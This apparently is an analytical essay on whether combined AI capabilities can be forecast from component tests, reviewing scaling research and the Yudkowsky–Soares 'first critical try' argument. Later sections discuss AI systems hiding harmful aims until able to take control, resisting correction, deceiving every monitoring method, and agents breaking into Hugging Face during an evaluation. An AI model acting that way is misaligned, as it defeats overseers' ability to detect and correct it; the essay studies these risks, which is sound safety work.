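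In an interview with Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, Schaeffer said there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". This conflates the question about size with the question about combination. His experiments are about size. His formula for accuracy is a product, so by his own account the whole does differ from the sum of its parts, and the formula explains why that difference need not be surprising.

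### Smooth steps and a sharp result

The same arithmetic applies to any task that requires a series of independent steps.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing 8 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 43.0% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 72.5% |

The reliability of each step rises by only 9 percentage points between the second row and the last, but the 32-step task goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. An evaluator who tracked only the complete task would see almost no success for several model sizes and then a jump, but one who knew the reliability of each step, and that the task's success rate is the product of those reliabilities, could calculate the whole last column before any model attempted the task.

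That evaluator would need precise measurements, though. If a model passes a step in 95 of 100 trials, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. The forecast success rate for 32 such steps then ranges from about 2% to 52%, which is too wide for most decisions. A real task may also need a different forecasting rule, as the 32-step network attack did.

The assumption that the parts improve smoothly can be wrong. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a theory by Michaud and colleagues in which a model's overall error is a sum over many small pieces of knowledge. The model could acquire each piece abruptly while its overall error still fell smoothly, because it acquires the pieces at different times. A smooth fall in overall error therefore doesn't guarantee that the particular step a theft depends on will improve smoothly.

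### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Several researchers have found jumps that remain under a finer measure. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. On two collections of exam questions, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the Brier score to make jumps disappear in another family of models, LaMDA, so whether a jump disappears depends on the model and task as well as the measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025)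 also reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures.

Wei and colleagues had raised a related objection. Giving no credit for partial answers may explain why final accuracy jumps, but it doesn't explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance.

Chance can also affect whether progress looks sudden. Developers start a model's training from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many small models that differed only in such random choices. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one good at addition problems longer than those in training and the other poor at them. A developer who trained one model at each size might see steady progress or a leap, depending on which group each model fell into. That developer could at best forecast the probability that the next model will have the ability.

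Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. For example, a system that completes 31 of the 32 steps in a theft hasn't stolen a company's files. A jump in completed thefts would be real even if the number of steps completed rose smoothly.

### Learning to draw a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, observed a combined ability appear during training. They trained an image generator on simple circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The training images covered only four of the eight possible combinations, and the model then had to draw the other four. Separate classifiers judged the shape, colour and size of each drawing, and the combined score was the product of their three probabilities.

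The score for a small blue triangle stayed low until around the 40th pass through the training data, then rose suddenly. Averaging the three judgements would have given an impression of steady progress, which Okawa and colleagues call deceptive because the model could not yet draw what they had asked for. The model got colour right last, and until then its low colour score kept the product of the three judgements low.

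They hypothesise that some of the sudden gains in large models arise in this way, and illustrate it with a simple calculation. If a model has the same chance q of learning each of n basic abilities at every time step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has learned all of them by time t is

(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n.

If the chance of learning an ability at each step is q = 0.05, the chance of having learned it is 64% after 20 steps and 95% after 60. The chance of having learned all of ten such abilities is about 1% after 20 steps and 62% after 60. Okawa and colleagues compare such effects to weak emergence, but this calculation does not fit Bedau's definition, because a short formula gives the answer without simulation.

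The experiment is weaker evidence that separate tests can predict a combination, because Okawa and colleagues judged shape, colour and size in the drawings of small blue triangles themselves. Their other results suggest that someone who tested the model's use of colour on easier combinations would have expected success too early. By about the 20th pass, the model could draw in blue when the requested combination differed from a training image in only one respect. It took twice as long to do so for the small blue triangle, which differed from every training image in at least two respects.

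Training on every separate feature was not always enough for a model to combine them correctly. When Okawa and colleagues chose four training combinations in which small size and shape were confusingly linked, the model drew small triangles when asked for circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying conclusions from such a small system directly to modern models.

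### A theory of combined skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) calculates how fast a language model should get better at combining skills as it grows. It assumes that understanding any passage requires a few randomly chosen skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to or knowing that demonstrations can turn violent. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about passages that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on questions about passages that require both.

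The theory starts from an observed pattern in how loss falls with size. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The rest falls by roughly half when developers use ten times as many parameters and ten times as much training text. Arora and Goyal assume that a model's mistakes on questions about the text closely follow this avoidable part.

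If the passages are joined in pairs, a joined passage contains a mistake when either half does, so the share with mistakes at most doubles. A larger model that makes half as many mistakes therefore does at least as well on joined passages as the smaller model did on single ones. Because the skills in each passage are random, the guarantee that held for single skills in the smaller model holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to groups of four.

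A set of 10,000 skills contains more than 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for the training text to have included them all. A model that is competent at even a tenth of these groups must have learned to combine skills in ways that text did not show.

If the assumptions hold, a developer can predict how average competence at combining skills will improve. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because most abilities improve gradually. But their guarantee may leave out a small share of skill groups, and the theory does not identify which ones. The guarantee also applies only to text like the training text, where skills occur together at random. A thief chooses skills for a purpose rather than at random, and the combination of planning, intrusion and persuasion could be among those the guarantee leaves out.

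### How far ahead researchers can forecast

Developers can accurately forecast pre-training loss across a wide range of model sizes, but forecasting what a model will be able to do is harder, especially while every existing model still performs at chance on the task.

Snell and colleagues tackled that case by giving small models extra training on the task. The ability then appeared in weaker models, and more training examples made it appear in even weaker ones. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to models with almost no extra training. On four standard tests, they predicted when the ability would appear to within a small margin of loss, in some cases using only models trained with a quarter of the necessary computing power. But larger models had already passed all four tests, so Snell and colleagues were predicting known results. The method also requires naming the ability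 in advance, and the developer would have to train small models to do a dangerous task in order to predict a dangerous ability.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives reason to doubt such forecasts in general. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, performance jumped, declined, rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, one group's results followed a clean trend and another's were irregular, although both groups had trained models on some of the same text.

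These results are weaker evidence about combination than they may seem. Lourie and colleagues counted improvement as predictable if it followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A sudden rise would fail that test even if an evaluator could have calculated it from the reliability of the steps. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. Its researchers trained models on 48 budgets and proposed a law that relates accuracy directly to the budget.

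Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, improved some forecasts by measuring more than right and wrong answers. They gave models a solution written by an expert and recorded how well the models predicted each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to a crucial step in the solution. Using early versions of one model, they forecast its accuracy on ten tests after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with more than 5 for forecasts from loss or computing power. But the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues have not shown that it works from one model size to another, or for agents.

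Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, made blind predictions of when models would gain the ability to continue a sequence that had already appeared in the same text. This ability arises suddenly in training and depends on a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous token. Howe measured the delay between the two in 30 small models, fixed a forecast interval, and then trained new models. The ability appeared within the interval in all 10 models with a wider network and in 9 of 10 trained on a different artificial language.

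The rule failed in tests Howe designed to break it. In a language where looking back was useful for other reasons, the mechanism also formed in 10 models that could never acquire the ability, and the rule wrongly predicted the ability in all of them. Changing the speed of learning more than doubled the delay. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, which then passed another blind test on five models. This is a single-author preprint about tiny models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. Still, Howe was able to predict the timing of a sudden gain by observing one of its parts, and the rule's failures show that a forecaster has to know what the model uses that part for.

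Forecasts for leading models have been less reliable when developers changed their training methods. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted the abilities of new models about half a year ahead by having judges compare transcripts from older tests. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which differed from the models used to calibrate the method. A developer may therefore do better to forecast a range than a single figure, and the upper end is the more useful number for a dangerous ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the upper end of what models can reach after further training and checks how stable that limit is over time.

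### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling sudden gains emergent. They argue that in the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a new, much shorter description, which leaves out most of the detail but still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without following any of its molecules. Under this definition, emergence need not be sudden, and a sudden change is not emergent unless it allows such a description.

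On this definition, emergence helps people predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld found simpler descriptions of this kind when they blurred Wolfram's rules. Scores for planning, intrusion and persuasion would also qualify if they were enough to forecast how often a system steals files. The general ability measure that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used for agents might qualify too.

Krakauer and colleagues would want more than a successful forecast before calling a capability emergent. They require that the network itself has formed a simpler internal representation that accounts for its success, and they do not accept a jump in test scores as evidence of one. This is a stricter standard than an evaluator needs, because a forecast can be useful before anybody understands why it works. But an internal explanation would give the evaluator better reason to trust the forecast on a new model.

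The definition doesn't guarantee that a given system has a simple description. A few totals can describe water partly because its molecules are all alike. Training adjusts every part of a language model separately, and Krakauer and colleagues think this makes claims of emergence harder to establish. They also cite researchers at Anthropic who found that describing a model's mechanisms faithfully seemed to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph", even in fairly simple situations.

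## Which claim the AI risk argument needs

Researchers can forecast some combined results and not others, and nobody appears to have made a blind prediction of a dangerous capability from component tests. People who warn of an AI catastrophe can build an argument on that uncertainty without claiming that combined behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

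1. Some hazards arise only when an AI system combines several capabilities.
2. Nobody can safely test the full combination before the first critical try.
3. The evidence available beforehand therefore comes from component tests and from milder conditions.
4. That evidence does not support a confident enough inference about how the full combination will behave.
5. So before the first critical try, nobody has good grounds for confidence that the system is safe.

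The conclusion does not imply that a catastrophe is likely, since a system can be safe even if nobody is yet justified in being sure of it. The fourth premise also has to cover more than test results, because a theory sometimes lets people infer a great deal from a few tests, as it does for Broad's observer with the clock.

### The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of difficulties, Yudkowsky states the second premise, that developers have to get *alignment* (giving a system aims that are safe for people) right on the first critical try. He accepts that they can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but says that once they run a system that could kill everyone, they cannot learn from a sufficiently bad mistake.

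He derives the third premise from the fact that developers train AI models by judging their outputs and adjusting the models accordingly. Developers cannot let a system kill its operators and then correct it, so they have to train the system at a level where failure is harmless. Its good behaviour then has to carry over to a level where failure is dangerous.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for the fourth premise. Some problems may not exist in weaker systems, since a system cannot consider a real opportunity to replace its programmers until it has one. He also guesses that around half the alignment problems of very intelligent systems will first appear after systems start to fake good behaviour. He gets that figure from an assumption that faking is about average in how early it appears, not from data. Finally, a fast gain in capability could defeat several safeguards at once. He compares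 this with human evolution. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they then acquired contraception and much other technology too quickly for evolution to respond.

Developers could try to provoke such problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky says this helps to the extent that they foresee all the problems, produce them, and find solutions that still work on the real ones. Meeting these conditions would, in effect, make the fourth premise false.

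He only implies the first premise, through examples such as a system that can design a microscopic machine and can also get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. Sienicki and Sienicki more directly trace the concern to a possible combination of properties, such as working across many fields, using external tools and carrying out long sequences of actions. They add that people can cause severe harm with systems that have little autonomy, so the premise covers only some hazards. They also insist that evidence for one step on a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole route. Similarly, a reassuring test of one component does not automatically show that the whole system is safe.

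In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide time into Before, when an AI system can neither kill everyone nor resist correction, and After, when it would succeed if it tried. The discussion under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes an example from their online material for the book. Someone thinking of making their co-worker Bob dictator of the country might first make him mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. This is a poor test, because Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still stop him.

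The example is about what Bob wants, not how well his skills work together, so the argument isn't about capabilities alone. Someone could use a composition rule to forecast correctly that a system would succeed at 9 in 100 staged thefts, and still not know whether it would ever steal files without instructions. Such a rule can establish safety by itself only if it shows that the system would fail to cause the disaster even if it tried. Otherwise, someone also has to forecast whether the system would try in conditions it has never encountered.

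Yudkowsky and Soares treat the fourth premise as a claim about what people know now, and neither relies on strong emergence. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that engineers with strong predictive theories have occasionally got something right on the first try, as with space probes. They think AI researchers clearly lack such theories.

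### What the fourth premise requires

The first claim, that combined effects differ from the baseline, is too weak to support the fourth premise. In the invented theft example, one extra component test was enough to forecast the result despite the interaction. When researchers know the rule for an interaction, they can still be confident in their forecasts.

Strong emergence would be more than enough for the AI risk argument, because if even complete knowledge of the parts could not reveal a system's behavior, component tests certainly couldn't. But a computer program is a poor candidate for strong emergence, and relying on it makes the argument easy to dismiss. A critic can truthfully reply that a model's output follows from its arithmetic, even though this doesn't help the developer predict the output.

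The horizontal condition fits the AI risk argument better, if it is changed to allow for incomplete knowledge. Boogerd and colleagues asked what anyone could deduce from complete knowledge of simpler combinations. A developer has only the tests that are safe to run and a limited time to run them, so the argument depends on whether those tests show how the capabilities will behave together.

The two payment systems gave different results only on the full combination, so tests that stop short of it may not reveal a dangerous system. But the fourth premise requires more than the possibility that a dangerous system would produce the same test results as a safe one. That possibility must also remain likely enough to matter after the tests. Any rule that people rely on could conceivably fail the next time, yet they still have good reason to drive across bridges.

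Suppose a developer thinks there is 1 chance in 10 that its system is of the dangerous kind. Since both kinds score zero on the smaller combinations, those tests leave the chance at 1 in 10. The developer then reads the activity logs. Suppose a dangerous system would show a warning sign there 90% of the time, and a harmless one never would. If the developer finds no sign, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to

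(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.011,

or about 1 in 91. For a theft of petty cash that may be reassuring enough, but for a catastrophe it isn't.

The horizontal condition is therefore enough for the fourth premise if it is read as a limit on the evidence available in time, and if the remaining chance of disaster is too high given the stakes. Read this way, it is far easier to defend than strong emergence, but also easier to overturn, because one informative test can do it. The premise may hold for one system and hazard but not another, or this year but not next.

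Weak emergence strengthens the argument only when running the system is dangerous. Running the Game of Life is harmless. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so developers cannot assume that testing an AI system is harmless. Restrictions may make the test harmless, but they may also suppress the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

If only a full run could reveal the result, and the full run is itself the dangerous act, a better theory of the parts would not help. The horizontal condition alone does not rule out that such a theory might succeed where the tests fail. However, weak emergence would have to apply to the specific question of whether a catastrophe happens. Nobody has shown that it does, and showing it would be at least as hard as it is for the R pentomino.

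### Three conclusions with different requirements

Some people conclude from this that separate danger levels for each capability are inadequate. That can be true even when capabilities do not interact. In the invented case, 50 successes in 100 on any component test counted as dangerous, so a system that scores 49 on all three tests is below every danger level. But if the theft requires all three abilities and they do not interact, the system should succeed with probability 0.49³, or about 12 times in 100, which is above the danger level of 5 in 100 for theft. A system that scores 90 on planning and 5 on the other two tests is above one danger level, yet it should succeed only about 2 times in 1,000. A developer who knows that the success rates multiply can correct both mistakes by setting a danger level for their product.

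Showing that component tests cannot replace end-to-end tests requires more. The horizontal condition must hold for the component tests that a developer can run. The end-to-end test does not have to be dangerous, and when it is safe, as with the mock company, the developer can run it. The studies of AI systems moderately support the claim that component tests cannot replace end-to-end tests, because models with similar separate scores often differed on combined tasks and no published rule has reliably predicted the difference.

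The strongest conclusion is that no evidence available beforehand could be enough. Establishing it would require showing that people could not get enough evidence from component tests, restricted runs, limited deployment, inspection of the model's internal workings, or any theory they could develop in time. The five-step argument does not go this far, because it concerns only the evidence people have.

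The difference affects policy. Someone who accepts the five steps can ask developers to delay a system until there is better evidence, while someone who thinks no evidence could ever be enough should oppose building it at all. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to stop before anyone builds a superintelligence, but their remarks about the textbook and the space probes imply only that present knowledge is inadequate.

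### Predicting the outcome without the moves

Someone who believes that combined behaviour is totally unpredictable can't consistently believe that disaster is nearly certain, because if nobody can predict anything about what an AI system will do, nobody can predict that it will kill everyone. They can still conclude that confidence in safety is unjustified, since that doesn't require predicting disaster. Similarly, a person who cannot tell whether a mushroom is poisonous has a good reason not to eat it.

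Yudkowsky does predict disaster, so he needs a fuller answer. He gives the basis for one in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, where he considers the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. To guess either player's next move, Yudkowsky would look for the best move he could find, so he would make the same guess for both. His belief that Kasparov is stronger doesn't change that guess, but it does change whom he expects to win. In a passage that *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* reproduces, he says he can predict the outcome "without being able to predict any of the intermediate steps of the process".

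Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls", such as exactly how events unfold, from "easy calls" about the overall result. They consider it an easy call that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, although they cannot say what strategy it would use.

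With chess ratings, we can calculate a player's odds of winning without knowing any of the moves. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the odds in that player's favour are 10^(d/400) to 1, ignoring draws. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives ratings of 3700 for Stockfish and 2882 for the best human on record. The difference of 818 points gives odds of about 111 to 1 in Stockfish's favour.

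The calculation works because a rating summarises the results of many complete games. Nobody has comparable end-to-end evidence for an AI takeover. Stockfish has a high rating but still misjudges some positions that people find easy, including an obvious draw in which one side has extra pieces. The same essay argues that an AI system could likewise win a struggle for control without being better than humans at everything.

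A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raises another difficulty under *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, pointing out that although a single fair coin toss is unpredictable, many tosses will predictably give about half heads. In 10,000 tosses, the share of heads will fall between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time. The coin has no goal, so an unpredictable process can have a predictable outcome simply because its variations average out.

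Another reader, in the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, compares Kasparov with a pinball machine. Someone who knows the probability of every bounce can show that the ball will reach the bottom. But the reader argues that to predict that Kasparov will win, one needs to know that he is trying to win, as well as the probability of each of his choices. Strictly, tables of his and his opponent's probable moves in every possible position would be enough. Nobody could compile such tables, so in practice the prediction does depend on knowing his aim.

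Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce aims as hard to foresee as the peacock's tail, which makes it harder to predict that those aims would lead to catastrophe. They answer that the details of the aims hardly matter. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that systems with very different aims would all benefit from having more resources and from keeping people from interfering. AI Frontiers reports their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy because they want the land, not because they dislike orangutans. Even if this argument is right, it adds a premise about how AI systems pursue their aims, which no claim about how capabilities combine would establish.

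A reviewer in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven and says it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If these questions are open, neither disaster nor safety is easy to predict, so the review leaves the five-step argument intact.

Anyone who predicts that a system would win is also predicting that its abilities will work together well enough, so they cannot also maintain that nobody can tell how abilities combine. Yudkowsky avoids this inconsistency by claiming that capabilities carry over to new conditions better than alignment does. He argues that the world corrects a system's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but does not correct aims that merely happened to fit the training cases. His argument therefore depends mainly on whether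 good behaviour carries over, and much less on whether capabilities interact.

### Whether gradual deployment supplies the missing tests

Critics who expect steady progress reject the sharp division between Before and After. One of them, an alignment researcher, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that AI capabilities have grown continuously and that different skills will pass human level at different times. People would then see many accidents before any system could destroy the world, and could use each accident to improve the next system. They would also have better AI tools for defence and research at every stage.

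The researcher extends the story of Bob to a series of Bobs, who would start as interns, then manage teams, then run a town and a province before anyone put one in charge of a country. To surprise everyone at the end, all the Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher considers this possible but highly unlikely, and expects that if people do fail, they will have missed many chances, not just one.

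This is a strong objection to the fourth premise as it applies to capabilities. Each time people use a system for a difficult task, they see how well its abilities work together. If the next system is only slightly more capable, the developer has to extend a composition rule only a little beyond the cases already observed.

All-or-nothing harms are an exception. If a company gave the first payment system its three capabilities one at a time, it would see no thefts after the first or second step, and after the third every attempt would succeed. Gradual deployment gives a warning only if the harm also grows gradually, or if somebody is watching for partial progress towards it.

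The objection is weaker when a system has a reason to hide what it would do. In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, one participant replies that people still have to apply lessons from failures they survived to conditions in which failure would kill them, even if the change from one to the other is gradual. Another answers that two situations can differ without differing in the relevant respects, as when a machine built in America works in Australia, which it usually does. That is a fair answer, and defenders of the fourth premise need to explain why this particular change in conditions matters.

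Their explanation is that a system's incentives change. It would gain little from trying to take control if it could not succeed, but it has a much stronger reason to try if it would succeed.

One participant describes a case in which gradual progress would not help much. Suppose systems with harmful aims can reliably hide them once they reach capability level X, but can take control only at a much higher level Y. Developers can catch and study such systems below X. Between X and Y, every system appears to behave well, no matter how slowly developers proceed, and the developers' methods get their first real test at Y. The systems caught below X may also be poor guides to the rest, because they were the ones that could not hide their aims.

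The researcher doubts that a system would wait like this, because it would have to care only about taking over the world and identify so closely with later models that it left the attempt to them. One participant on the other side concedes that a system with only a 10% chance of success might try anyway, because it expects more powerful systems to replace it. That would give people a warning. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether harmful aims usually become visible before systems can conceal them. Developers can start to investigate this with the systems they have. Another participant is discouraged by the results so far, because models still misbehave on tasks well within their abilities.

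Gradual progress also helps only if people have time to learn from it. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, estimates without a calculation that three years of work on near-human systems would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third. If the estimate were right, a 30% risk would fall to 10%. That would be a large improvement, but the risk would still be far too high for confidence in safety.

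### The chance that the rule fails

How confident a developer should be before a first critical try depends on the stakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to calculate what is at issue. They point out that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is

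P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. In one of their examples, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and 1 chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over 1 in a million, or a thousand times the reported figure.

For combined AI capabilities, let A mean that the composition rule holds. Suppose the rule gives a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe, the developer is 95% sure of the rule, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.10 if the rule fails. The risk is then

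0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005095,

or about 0.5%. This is 51 times the rule's own forecast, and 98% of it comes from the chance that the rule fails. If the developer refined the forecast until it was a hundred times smaller, the total would still be 0.5%. Halving the chance that the rule fails would nearly halve the risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a forecast is already close to zero, doubts about the rule behind it should raise the risk estimate rather than lower it, because almost any other value is higher. The adjustment usually matters much less for a forecast that isn't close to zero, such as 10%.

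The result depends heavily on the two inputs hardest to estimate. The table keeps the rule's forecast at 0.0001 and varies the other inputs.

| Chance that the rule fails | Risk if failure brings a 1% chance of catastrophe | Risk if it brings a 10% chance | Risk if it brings a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.91% |
| 0.05 | 0.06% | 0.51% | 4.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.21% | 2.0% | 18% |

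The largest figure is about 900 times the smallest. A developer therefore cannot use the formula to determine how large the risk is, but can use it to identify which numbers need support.

Ord and colleagues suggest breaking down the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. For a composition rule, the theory might be that interactions among more than three capabilities are negligible. The model would list the relevant capabilities and steps, and the calculations would turn test scores into a forecast. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.99 multiply to about 0.95, so being 95% sure of a rule requires high confidence in every part of it.

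An incomplete model can be disastrous even when the theory is sound. In 1954, American scientists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15 because they had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. A developer could make the same kind of mistake by omitting a capability from a composition rule. AISI's older tests had this flaw, since they left out the original security research that helped models solve Zero Energy.

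The best evidence for a low failure rate would be a record of blind predictions. Showing with 95% confidence that the rule fails less than 5% of the time would take 59 independent predictions, all successful, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Even that record would apply only to similar systems. Howe's first rule for the timing of a sudden gain, for example, did well in blind tests until the setting changed.

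The chance of catastrophe if the rule fails is even harder to estimate. A rule can fail by overestimating a system's abilities. If it underestimates them, a catastrophe still happens only if someone uses the system to cause serious harm, or the system does so unprompted, and other safeguards also fail. Evidence about the system's aims and those safeguards could therefore justify a probability well below 0.10. Yudkowsky would presumably choose one far above 0.10, since he expects a very powerful system built with present techniques to kill everyone.

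Debates about particle colliders show how such estimates can change. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a safety analysis that, under one set of assumptions, put the chance of a catastrophe at no more than 1 in 5,000 and called this a comfortable margin. The limit was lowered to 1 in 50,000 after a critic pointed out problems. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small adds no useful reassurance if there is even a 1 in a billion chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

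A safety argument can be flawed even when the danger is small, though. One collider had operated for five years before researchers noticed that its safety case relied on the Earth's survival, which people would have observed however dangerous the collisions were. When they corrected the argument, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. Physicists also knew that cosmic rays had produced collisions at even higher energies throughout the universe without destroying the stars. AI developers have no comparable natural evidence about powerful AI systems.

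What counts as "confident enough" depends on how much risk people would accept. Ord and colleagues consider, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for an event that would kill 6.5 billion people. The chance that the argument fails, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does, would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the composition rule has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe after a failure would have to be below 3 in a million. Nobody has published evidence that would support such a figure for a powerful AI system. Large benefits might justify a higher limit, but the developer would need to make that case separately.

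Critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to bring disaster. People have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe, although they disagree about how plausible these are.

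A developer can reduce the chance of being wrong by adding independent arguments for safety. Suppose it has three forecasts, one each from component tests, restricted runs and inspection of the model's internal workings, and each has a 5% chance of being unsound. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 1 in 8,000. But if there is also a 2% chance that the system can deceive all three methods, the chance that they all fail is at least 2%, however many similar methods the developer adds.
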